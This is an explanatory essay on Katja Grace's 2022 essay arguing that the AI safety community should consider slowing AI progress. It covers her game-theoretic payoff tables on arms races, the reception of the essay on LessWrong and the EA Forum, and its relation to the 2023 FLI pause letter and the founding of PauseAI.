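# Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" and the 2023 pause debate

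## What did Grace's essay argue, and against whom?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace asks whether people who fear that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity should try to slow AI progress, and complains that most of them had dismissed the idea with little thought. She published the essay on 22 December 2022 on the website of AI Impacts, a project she runs that researches decision-relevant questions about the future of AI. In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said the project mostly works on much easier questions that feed into the big ones, such as how fast cotton gins improved, as a clue to how often technology advances in jumps. AI Impacts was then part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations devoted to the danger of superhuman AI, though Grace described it as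 "pretty separate".

Two better-known calls for restraint came within five months of Grace's essay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. The campaign group PauseAI started in May.

A pause in this sense is a temporary stop to training AI systems above a stated level. Grace wrote about the broader idea of a slowdown, which covers any deliberate reduction in the speed of dangerous AI development, and described three versions. Progress in general might slow, for example if funding for the whole field fell. People and money might move from the work that leads most directly to danger, such as very large models, to other projects. Or researchers might stop whole categories of work until they had strong grounds for thinking them safe,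 which could mean forever if a system is intrinsically unsafe.

### The view she opposed

The essay's audience was the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI, many of them on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One of the community's central projects was technical alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Grace opens with a mock conversation about that project. Some people propose to prevent disaster by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI. They agree that this is ambitious, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. When somebody then suggests stopping others from building the dangerous machines, they reply that coordinating so many people would be delusional.

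She says her view about this double standard may be her strongest. She argues that people met the huge difficulties of alignment research with huge efforts, but treated the difficulties of slowing AI, which may be no larger, as a reason to drop the subject. She acknowledges that she had seen only her own corner of a large community, and that people there already thought hard about not speeding AI up, favouring safer lines of research over riskier ones, and coordinating a slowdown later. But she found no serious consideration of slowing AI down now, under that name.

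The people she answers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. Yudkowsky had written that if the most careful labs backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Byrnes expected regulation of AI research to fail because voters and politicians like things that create jobs and cure diseases, and he thought trying would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

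Her main foil was Scott Alexander, who had surveyed the question in August 2022 in a widely read blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. As Grace states them, Alexander raised three objections:

- **Losing a race.** Pressure from the AI safety community would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so that reckless ones, or other countries, would get there first.
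- **The difficulty of coordination.** Escaping the race would take agreement across the whole world, and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to.
- **Betraying friends.** Agitating for slower progress would be "defecting" against the people who build AI, whose goodwill helps to get safety taken seriously inside their labs.

That is a fair digest, though Alexander is less settled in the original post on Astral Codex Ten. He presents the race objection as a choice between OpenAI getting superintelligence in 2040, Facebook getting it in 2044 and China getting it in 2048. He says that the first two dates are made up, and that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. He also reports that when he calls a deal with China really hard, AI policy people ask him whether it is harder than technical alignment, and he concedes the point. This exchange already contains most of Grace's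 complaint about double standards. He takes a firm position only on the third objection, calling the case for turning on the AI companies "pretty slim".

Alexander did not want to be Grace's opponent. An archive page for his post, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, includes two later notes from him. In September 2022, after Grace had criticised the post in an interview, he wrote that he had meant it as an overview of opinions and was not sure that she disagreed with him. By March 2023 people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI, and he asked them to stop, writing "I'm not against it". So Grace was attacking a real position, but it was more an attitude common in a community than a view that any one person formally defended. Others had challenged it before her. Alexander's post links to two earlier essays in favour of slowing AI, and he writes that "why not slow AI?" is the most common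 question he gets when he writes about AI safety.

Grace suspected that some of the resistance to slowing AI had little to do with argument. Advanced AI might greatly extend lives, so a delay could mean that people alive today die shortly before they would have benefited. People who love technology dislike siding with Luddites, and building minds out of mathematics is fascinating work. She also tentatively described a habit of treating every force as either zero or infinite, so that a regulation that fails to stop every dangerous project counts as worthless.

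### Her replies

Grace saw a belief in technological inevitability behind much of the dismissal, the view that any feasible and valuable technology will get built whatever anyone decides. She replies that an AI that would very probably kill its makers has no value to them, so economic incentives would lead them to build it only by mistake. Even if the AI did look valuable to the people deciding, she argues, people have often forgone technologies that seemed valuable, or pursued them far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Human cloning is one of about ten examples she lists. She adds that the economic pressure to develop a technology is often weak even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans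 in 1930 alone. The penicillin example shows that valuable technologies can be delayed for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that people can delay them deliberately.

Grace argues that much coordination looks nothing like what she thinks her opponents pictured, a binding treaty among all the world's powers, each tempted to cheat. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit and everyone knows it. Even people who find Victorian dress prettier almost never wear it in the street, because it would now be odd. Norms about acceptable speech spread because people punish those who break them, and sometimes those who fail to join in the punishing. If AI is as dangerous as the AI safety community believes, good information might achieve much of what would otherwise require a treaty, and separate countries might arrive at similar rules for similar reasons.

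The argument relies a good deal on the sand example, and critics identified a weakness in it. Eating slightly more sand is never beneficial, but building an AI slightly better than the current best usually is, because it predicts proteins or draws pictures better without killing anyone. The danger lies past some unknown threshold, and a single lab that thinks the threshold is further away than its rivals do can keep going after they stop.

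Grace answers the charge of betrayal mostly by objecting to its wording. She argues that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, and that a push for caution serves many of them, since the median respondent in a survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance of that outcome at 5 to 10%. Nor, in her view, do they have a moral right to endanger everyone else. She thinks people who fear retaliation from AI labs should say "we might get punished", which can be weighed as a practical concern, and avoid the word "defect", which assumes the cautious side is in the wrong. The "we" in such discussions also irritates her. Even if the AI safety community had to stay on good terms with the labs, most of humanity is outside that community, and some of those people could push for caution instead. She applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if only fear of China keeps the United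 States from accepting limits on AI, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

Grace allows that these efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but she thinks that could still be worth a lot. One year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and safety work needs only a small fraction of them. Governments and alliances change, and public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when Covid spread, so a year's delay might lead to further delay. She adds that regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back for much longer than a year or two. Regulators need not understand AI well, since it takes far less understanding to obstruct an activity than to make it go right.

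Grace leaves one group of objections open. Fast progress now might be safer, because it would be smoother and would leave less room for one party to pull ahead suddenly. The underlying worry is usually called overhang, meaning that unused computing power or know-how builds up during a slowdown and could allow a sudden jump afterwards. Safety research might also work best on systems close to the dangerous ones, in which case any delay would be better saved for later. Grace calls these points plausible, and "also plausibly wrong", and says she knows of no decisive analysis.

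The essay's conclusion is modest. Near the start, Grace says that a first guess about whether to try to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". By the end, she could "go either way" on whether any near-term intervention is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses yes. She argues without hedging only that the subject deserves thought and that none of the objections she had met justified dismissing it at once.

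### Is it really an arms race?

Grace responds most carefully to the objection about losing a race, using a series of small games. In a strict arms race, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does. In Grace's version, two sides each start with ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a side that builds more than the other takes the other's ten. If your rival builds, you lose 1 by building too and 10 by holding back. If your rival holds back, you gain 9 by building and nothing by holding back. So you build, your rival reasons the same way, and you both end up one unit poorer than if neither had built.

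In what Grace calls the suicide race, if anyone builds AI, everything is destroyed. Both sides lose their ten units, and a side that builds also wastes the one unit it spent. Nobody who understands this game wants to build, and having a rival is no reason to hurry.

In the interesting intermediate case, building AI brings a 50% chance of doom, whether one side does it or both, and the ordinary arms race resumes if the world survives. If both sides build, each loses 1 for certain and another 10 half the time, for an average of −6. A lone builder loses 1 and then has even odds of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1. The side that held back loses 10 whether its rival wins or the catastrophe happens.

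| Average payoff (you, rival) | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| You hold back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If the other side builds, building yields −6 rather than −10, and if the other side refrains, refraining yields 0 rather than −1. Mutual building and mutual restraint are both stable, but mutual restraint is much better, so the two sides can gain by talking.

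Grace says only that very low odds of doom would bring back the arms race and very high odds would bring back the suicide race. She does not work out where these changes happen, but her payoffs determine it. If *p* is the chance of doom, building alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the zero from mutual restraint as long as *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if *p* is below 45%, and holding back is if *p* is above 90%.

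Between those points, the better choice depends on how likely you think your rival is to build. At a 50% chance of doom, building is the better bet once you put that likelihood above 20%. The threshold rises to 50% when the chance of doom is 60%, and to 80% when it is 75%. Mutual restraint may be stable once both sides trust it, but at even odds of doom each side must be more than 80% confident that the other won't build.

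Grace stresses that all the numbers are invented, and human extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. If each side loses 100 from doom and nothing else changes, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, which is inside the range that the median surveyed researcher gave. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because in this model, if your rival is going to build anyway, the risk of doom is the same whether or not you build too. Raising the stakes therefore greatly strengthens the case for mutual restraint but not the case for holding back alone.

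Her more elaborate model drops an assumption behind that result. In it, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities (making AI more powerful), and part of each side's safety work also protects the other. She tries a case that seems to favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is somewhat likelier to misuse a victory, and the rival is putting all its effort into capabilities. In her model, you should still put all your effort into safety, even though this cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival, and a half-safe rival is better than an even chance of winning with your own unsafe system. She does not think these models are very good, but they support the limited claim that whether to go faster or slower is not obvious and depends on quantities nobody has measured.

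In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, her plain-language version for TIME in 2023, Grace listed several things that simple models miss. One is how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. Another is that the players are not whole societies. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved but little to most people. People can also change the game by talking, making commitments and checking on them, and lobbying for rules. In a later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she answers the objection that companies are plainly racing. She says people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it, like cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do.

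In an open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies describe something close to the game in the table. They say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for jointly controlling the pace of frontier AI development, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

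Other critics objected that Grace had discussed arms races through made-up payoffs and left out the most obvious real case, the research on nuclear weapons during the Second World War. The complaint is fair. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely but could not quite rule it out. That they went ahead anyway is awkward for Grace, although under her own model, building is also the right choice when the chance of doom is very small. The mere suspicion of a German bomb was enough to drive the race. The German programme was years from a usable bomb and never had high priority, according to Preston (2017), and the Allies learned this only after Germany fell.

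It is unclear how closely the bomb resembles AI. Ord (2022) notes that all five major powers attempted to build one during the Second World War, but the world was then in a total war, the bomb was plainly a weapon, and companies may now matter more than national programmes. Alexander came round to a similar view in a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that a country either had the bomb or did not, whereas being two years behind in AI normally means having slightly worse AI. He makes an exception for a system that improves itself to overwhelming power almost overnight, but everyone he knows who expects that also expects it to end in disaster.

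## Did the essay change what AI safety researchers thought about slowing AI?

Some people who read Grace's essay when it came out believe it changed the debate, and the AI safety community certainly noticed it. It is much harder to tell how much of the change came from her, because opinion had begun to shift before she published and several larger events pushed it the same way within a few months.

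### Scores, votes and links

Most of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. Readers of both sites vote posts up or down, and established users' votes count for more. On LessWrong, the essay has 182 comments and 551 points, the fifth-highest score among posts from 2022. Grace's copy on the EA Forum reached 339 points.

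Editors on both sites also curated the essay, highlighting it for readers. The LessWrong editor did so despite being broadly sceptical of existing attempts at coordination. The EA Forum's curator praised about ten passages and had not previously come across its argument that pushing for caution does not betray AI researchers.

LessWrong users review each year's posts about a year later, with some hindsight. After the nomination phase, *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed Grace's essay ninth by votes among 339 nominated posts. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks it fourth of the 168 posts eligible for the final vote, behind two gloomy posts by Yudkowsky and a reply to him. An earlier post in favour of holding AI back, by a user called lc, has 679 points, more than Grace's, but came only 29th in that vote.

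In December 2023, Grace's essay had 17 pingbacks (links from other LessWrong posts), while *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, had 158. The comparison is a little unfair because *AGI Ruin* had been out for six months longer, and links to the copies of Grace's essay on the AI Impacts site and the EA Forum didn't count. Still, the ninefold gap suggests that other LessWrong writers built on the essay much less often than one would expect from its votes.

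Votes mainly show that readers found a post worth reading. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of Grace's essay slightly opposed slowing AI but still supported curating the essay because they thought its individual arguments were good. No one asked voters what they had thought beforehand, and the vote counts leave out anyone in an AI lab or a government who doesn't use these sites.

### What readers remembered

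Three people wrote short reviews of the essay for LessWrong's annual vote. One reviewer, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, found the essay's influence hard to judge but guessed that it was very large. He recalled a fairly large shift in strategy at about the time it came out, when slowing AI became a much more common goal for him and many others.

Habryka was well placed to see such a shift, but he was not a detached observer. Grace thanks him in the essay, and he had read a draft about a year and a half before his review, probably around the middle of 2022. The draft had made him very hesitant, and he thought later events had partly vindicated his hesitation. People around him were now promoting slowdown in ways that struck him as more rhetorical than reasoned, and he feared that public campaigning had made it too late for a sane conversation about the downsides.

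The second reviewer wrote that the essay went against the prevailing narrative and did "some of the work of changing the narrative". The third called it quite influential but said that the review was basically a formality, because users can vote on a post only after somebody has reviewed it. None of the three named another person or an organisation that changed course because of the essay.

A few readers come closer to that. One told Grace on the EA Forum that Alexander's arguments had seemed really convincing, but that she had moved this reader away from his view. Another commenter recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that they wished dangerous research could become embarrassing to do. Yudkowsky apparently replied that human psychology doesn't work that way. The commenter had since come to disagree, because human genetic engineering already carries that sort of stigma, but did not credit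 Grace with the change.

Commenters also disagreed about how closed-minded the community had been before the essay. Andrew Critch, a researcher who had left MIRI for academia, wrote that he had been saying since about 2017 that ordinary people could easily understand the danger from AI. He felt that even suggesting outsiders were worth coordinating with was "fraught" on LessWrong. Others thought this very unfair, and one replied that the entire field of AI governance rests on that idea. If they were right, the essay cannot have overturned a consensus against working with outsiders. But a person can believe that governments should help to manage AI and still dismiss any attempt to slow it down, so the reply to Critch does not answer most of Grace's complaint. Another commenter, who had argued since 2020 that nobody should build such a technology before proving it safe, had found little support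 for this in the community.

### Objections to slowdown as a strategy

Several well-informed readers agreed with Grace that slowing AI deserved thought, but remained doubtful after considering it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, commented on a draft and gave two main reasons for doubt, leaving aside whether a slowdown was feasible. The first was overhang, meaning that a misaligned system that arrived after a delay could take over more easily because it would have cheaper computers and better algorithms to exploit.

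His second reason was that a slowdown would probably slow careful developers the most. For example, the public might demand limits on computing power for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Those limits might apply to companies that talk about AGI and employ safety teams, but miss those that scoff at the idea of AGI and say they are only making powerful tools.

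Grace partly agreed with the first point when she spoke to Hear This Idea in the spring of 2023. She said that if a lab doesn't train its next model but chips keep improving, the real progress may continue out of sight. She was more skeptical that a careful company with a long lead would pause just before its systems became dangerous. She doubted that a company on the verge of enormous power would choose the right moment or stop for long. She thought a six-month pause in 2023 could well be longer than any pause a company would volunteer at that later point, though she added that she was "definitely naive" about this.

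How much overhang builds up depends on what makes chips improve. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, discussed this in December 2022 under peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), an EA Forum post that shared the essay. Chips had mostly become cheaper for reasons that had little to do with the most powerful AI systems, such as the video game market, but he thought this might be changing. Later commenters on LessWrong argue that AI progress has since sped up chip manufacture and prompted companies to build and restart nuclear power plants, so slowing AI would also slow the growth of the overhang.

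That seems right for hardware, and it makes Shah's first objection weaker than it was in 2022. It helps less with algorithms, which researchers can keep improving on the computers they already have. One commenter guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because people would work on better algorithms instead of bigger models. The problem in Shah's second example comes from how the rule is drafted. A limit on computing power that applied regardless of what a company said it was building would avoid the problem, but it might be harder to pass.

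A long comment, apparently by the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that the people with the power to slow AI mostly did not believe in the danger. In his experience, policymakers and machine-learning researchers found the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from rapid progress. They also valued those gains more, and feared each other more, than Grace's payoff tables suggested. He recalled that President Obama had asked advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the danger, and had concluded that the danger could be ignored for the time being. Most AI companies spent almost nothing on safety, so he did not expect them to give up profitable products for it.

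He wanted to begin with easier requests, such as for research that could demonstrate the danger and for access to models for safety testing. He argued that if scientists and officials came to believe in the risk, much larger measures would follow, including safety budgets in the tens of billions of dollars. This is a good argument against making slowdown the first demand, but a weaker one against Grace, who also expected good information to contribute much to slowing AI.

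Another commenter answered that public opinion was already shifting quickly, citing conversations with Uber drivers and reading on Reddit, which he admitted was a terrible sample. Shulman thought the public's worry was real but weaker than its worry about climate change, which hasn't stopped fossil fuel production. A third commenter replied that even weaker opposition had slowed genetically modified crops, because they were new and governments could restrict them at little immediate cost, while whole economies already ran on fossil fuels. If so, AI becomes harder to slow as more of the economy depends on it, which is a reason to act early.

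More recently, Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, has disputed that persuasion is the bottleneck. He thinks most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI. A lack of awareness is easier to fix than considered disbelief, but Alfour has a stake in this diagnosis because he designed a campaign for the group ControlAI around it.

Readers also disagreed about whether to seek allies outside AI safety. One commenter, Remmelt, suggested working with movements for privacy and digital rights, which already oppose the way companies are scaling up AI. Shulman expected those movements to demand more privacy law, but he did not think they would fight for a ban on spending $10 billion on chips for a single model when they considered the disaster it was meant to prevent imaginary. Grace had argued that clumsy regulation slows things down well enough,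 but his reply implies that rules written to address other harms may slow AI in general without stopping the most dangerous projects.

Some people doubted that even a frightened government would act sensibly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had earlier asked why anyone expected governments to stop dangerous AI when they hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Several people repeated his question in the comments on Grace's essay and said they had seen no good answer. One commenter pointed to the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, a costly and unprecedented measure with no counterpart in biology. The restrictions show that a government can act forcefully on AI, but they were aimed at a rival and don't show that the United States would agree to limit its own AI development.

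A commenter named Mauricio proposed preparing now for a slowdown that would happen later. He guessed that an extra year to study much more advanced systems might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as an extra year with the systems of 2022. He also expected companies and governments to be more willing to act after a clear demonstration of the danger. He acknowledged that early years would also be valuable if researchers need many consecutive years to discard bad theories and find better ones.

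Grace's interviewers raised a similar worry, that people who call for restraint too early use up their credibility. She thought calling for a slowdown was more like placing a bet than drawing down a fixed stock, because people who turn out to be right about the danger end up with more influence. She also expected an early slowdown to provide practice and to be easier to arrange than one attempted when particular people stood to make a lot of money the following year. Neither Grace nor her interviewers had much evidence about how the public would react to a slowdown followed by several uneventful years, which was the crux of their disagreement.

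Brundage's main complaint was that Grace had grouped very different policies together. Her ideas included cutting investment in computing power, moving researchers into safety work, deploying systems more cautiously and raising the alarm. He wrote that many of these were already happening and that only some amounted to slowing AI. He preferred to reserve the term for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. When another commenter suggested that cautious deployment would cut funding and so slow progress anyway, he answered that the money for new algorithms and large training runs depended only loosely on deployment. He agreed, though, that people had done relatively little work on slowing AI in his narrower sense.

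His complaint also makes the essay's influence harder to measure, because a researcher who favoured cautious deployment in 2021 could have described the same opinion as support for "slowing down AI" in 2023 and seemed to have changed their mind.

### What else was changing minds

Grace wrote in the essay that "a bunch of other people" had also recently come to think it was a mistake to neglect slowing AI, and that people had moved toward her views over months of conversation. She did not claim to have started the shift, but some of her influence may predate the essay's publication, which makes it hard to compare opinion before and after December 2022.

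Others had also made the case in public. In April 2022, lc posted *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, and its high score shows that LessWrong readers were receptive to the idea more than eight months before Grace published. *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* followed in November. Yudkowsky's two posts from the spring, *AGI Ruin* and an announcement that MIRI would now aim to "die with dignity", probably helped indirectly, because readers who became convinced that researchers would not solve alignment in time had a reason to want more time.

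OpenAI's products may also have contributed. ChatGPT came out three weeks before the essay and GPT-4 less than three months after it. Anyone could try them, so people who had never read a forum post about rapid progress in AI could see it for themselves. At the end of March 2023, days after the FLI letter, Yudkowsky called for a complete halt in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. A commenter on that article had noticed a significant change "in the past few weeks" in what it seemed possible to talk about, which points to GPT-4 and the letter more than to an essay from December. The LessWrong reviewer dated the shift to around the essay's publication, but he was describing the strategies people pursued, which may have changed earlier than what they felt able to say in public.

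The shift itself was large. In 2022 Grace complained that the idea of slowing AI hardly got a hearing. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a later critique, treats slowing or halting AI research as the political strategy of the whole coalition worried about AI, and calls that strategy hopelessly confused.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably did more than any essay to make people want a slowdown, but Grace had answered two common objections to one, that China would win the race and that coordination was impossible. People continued to use her essay for these answers. BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory courses, included it in its AI safety training, and one participant wrote on the EA Forum that it would start great discussions at the next group meeting. The participant sympathised with Grace's thinking but doubted that the world could agree on principles and act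 on them quickly enough.

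## What links the essay to the FLI pause letter and to PauseAI?

FLI's open letter is dated 22 March 2023, exactly three months after Grace published her essay. Grace knew people at FLI, the two texts share some arguments, and when Hear This Idea interviewed her that spring, the host said her essay "preempted" the letter. But these links don't show that the essay led to the letter. In its own accounts of the letter's origin, FLI cites GPT-4 and the speed of progress. The founder of PauseAI had been thinking about the danger for years.

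### What the letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. These had to be strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

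The pause would have let most AI work continue. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) explained that the request concerned only the few companies able to train models more powerful than GPT-4, and did not affect existing products. FLI suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a limit on training computation. This was a narrow slowdown compared with the options in Grace's essay.

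The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and FLI's page now lists 31,810 signatures. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who hadn't signed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Within days, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it.

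Grace's essay had evidently not settled the objection about losing a race, even on LessWrong, where it had scored so well and readers were most likely to have seen it. One reader there argued that the letter in effect asked OpenAI, which at least took the danger seriously, to give up six months of its lead while Meta, Baidu and others caught up. FLI answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. Another reader liked the idea of a six-month pause but refused to sign. He didn't believe that any protocol could make future AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and he expected companies to hold his signature against him when he said so later.

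### Where the letter came from

At the end of the essay, Grace thanks 28 people by name for "discussion and/or encouragement", including Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI. This is the firmest link between the essay and the letter. It shows that Grace was in touch with senior people at FLI before December 2022, but not what they took from her. The list also includes Shah and Habryka, who both had serious doubts about slowing AI. Ideas may just as easily have passed from Aguirre and Tallinn to Grace.

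According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, whom it doesn't name. Grace ran a small research project, so she could have been one of them, but the way she talks about signing suggests that she saw the letter only once it was finished.

The letter based its case for acting in March 2023 on a statement by OpenAI. The company had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of computing power. FLI replied that this point had arrived. A footnote cites twelve works on the dangers of AI, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but nothing by Grace. This is weaker evidence against a link between the letter and her essay than it looks, because the essay mostly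 takes the danger for granted. The essay was more relevant to the letter's line about other technologies that society has paused, but the footnote there cites no sources. It gives four examples, two of which Grace had also used.

In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads FLI, explained what he had been trying to accomplish. He said that AI had advanced much faster than many experts predicted, and that a lot of people were anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. He wanted to make it respectable to ask whether to slow down, and said he never expected an immediate pause. He didn't mention Grace, but Albergotti didn't ask him what he had been reading.

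Some of Tegmark's arguments do resemble Grace's. He told Albergotti that superintelligence is not inevitable and that the problem of China is overhyped, because the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something that could overthrow it. Grace had written that any rational government should worry about losing power to such systems. In April 2023 Tegmark told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI was not an arms race but a "suicide race", the name Grace had given to one of her games in December. Despite the striking overlap, he could easily have come up with the pun independently, and Grace notes in the essay that Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and perhaps Critch, had made similar points about racing.

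Grace and FLI also favour the same precedent, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. But FLI held its own conference at Asilomar in 2017, and the letter cites the principles from it. People in a circle this small could easily have picked up these ideas from one another without reading the essay.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories of the FLI letter whose addresses they could find, along with nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

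Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw that the famous names would give it public impact.

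The signatories mostly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. The signatories' worries ranged from disinformation and lost jobs to the growing power of a few companies and the treatment of badly paid workers who label data.

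The students do not thank Grace by name or cite her work, although some respondents stayed anonymous. A few of the opinions resemble hers. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and three respondents suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The signatories, however, mostly held the view of the AI race that Grace had attacked. They described companies trapped by competition, each afraid to slow down because it didn't trust the others to do the same. The students named this trap Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". If the essay had influenced these signatories much, at least one of them would probably have questioned whether AI is a race at all. But most of them worked outside the AI safety community, so the study provides little evidence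 about signatories who belonged to it.

It does support Grace's claim that people outside the community could push for caution. Most of these signatories wanted AI to slow down but didn't expect it to kill everyone.

### Grace's own part in 2023

Grace signed the FLI letter. She told the Hear This Idea podcast that someone writing such a letter should worry that it might flop and make a pause look hopeless. Once the letter exists, she said, a potential signer only has to decide whether they want it to have more support. She thought even a failed letter would help the next attempt if it attracted a lot of attention.

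The objection that stood out to her was that a pause might take away the leading companies' head start and so speed up the race afterwards. She conceded that if the only choices were a six-month pause or none, it might be better to have one company further ahead, which might then pause near the end. But she thought both outcomes were pretty bad. She also thought a short pause was likely to lead to a substantial one, and found it "doomy" to refuse to try out of fear of getting only the short one.

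Her interviewers asked whether it would be wiser to ask for less, such as for labs to share their safety research. Grace replied that it depends on how far your goal is from what will happen by default. A request that people already find reasonable does little to widen the range of ideas they take seriously (the Overton window). If your goal is far outside that range and time is short, she would ask for the goal itself or something close to it.

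She also made what she called a wild proposal, that the United States could slow down a lot without waiting for a deal with China. In ordinary diplomacy, each side promises not to rush while implying that rushing would be advantageous. A country that stopped would be giving something up, so its rival might conclude that the danger was real. Grace offered this as something to explore, and it depends on China interpreting the slowdown as fear of AI rather than as a chance to get ahead.

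FLI's later campaigning gives weak support to Grace's view of large requests. Its 2025 statement went well beyond a six-month pause, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI lists 134,015 signatures for that statement, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. The larger request didn't deter people from signing, but AI was also far more familiar by 2025, so the rise doesn't show that the letter had widened the range of acceptable ideas.

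On 31 May 2023, TIME published the article in which Grace denied that AI was an arms race. A day earlier, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Grace cited the statement and her own survey of AI researchers to show that experts were scared.

She then replaced the essay's payoff tables with an analogy in which a crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might otherwise sprint less carefully. The analogy makes her point well for readers who accept that the ice is thin, which many of her opponents disputed. The article brought part of the essay's case to a general audience, but it doesn't mention the FLI letter.

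### How PauseAI began

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the FLI letter inspired PauseAI's name and that FLI is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI's *About Us* says the group began with Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. He founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

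In two accounts, OpenAI's products, rather than an essay, moved Meindertsma to act. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he recalled that he had been thinking about AI safety for about seven years, but as an interesting, abstract problem for somebody else to fix. Then GPT-3 and GPT-4 arrived. Around the launch of GPT-4 he realized that the disaster could happen in his lifetime, and for about two months he cried every few days. Meaker (2023) writes in *SAFETY FIRST* that he had been interested in AI for a couple of years and became worried by the sudden growth that followed ChatGPT.

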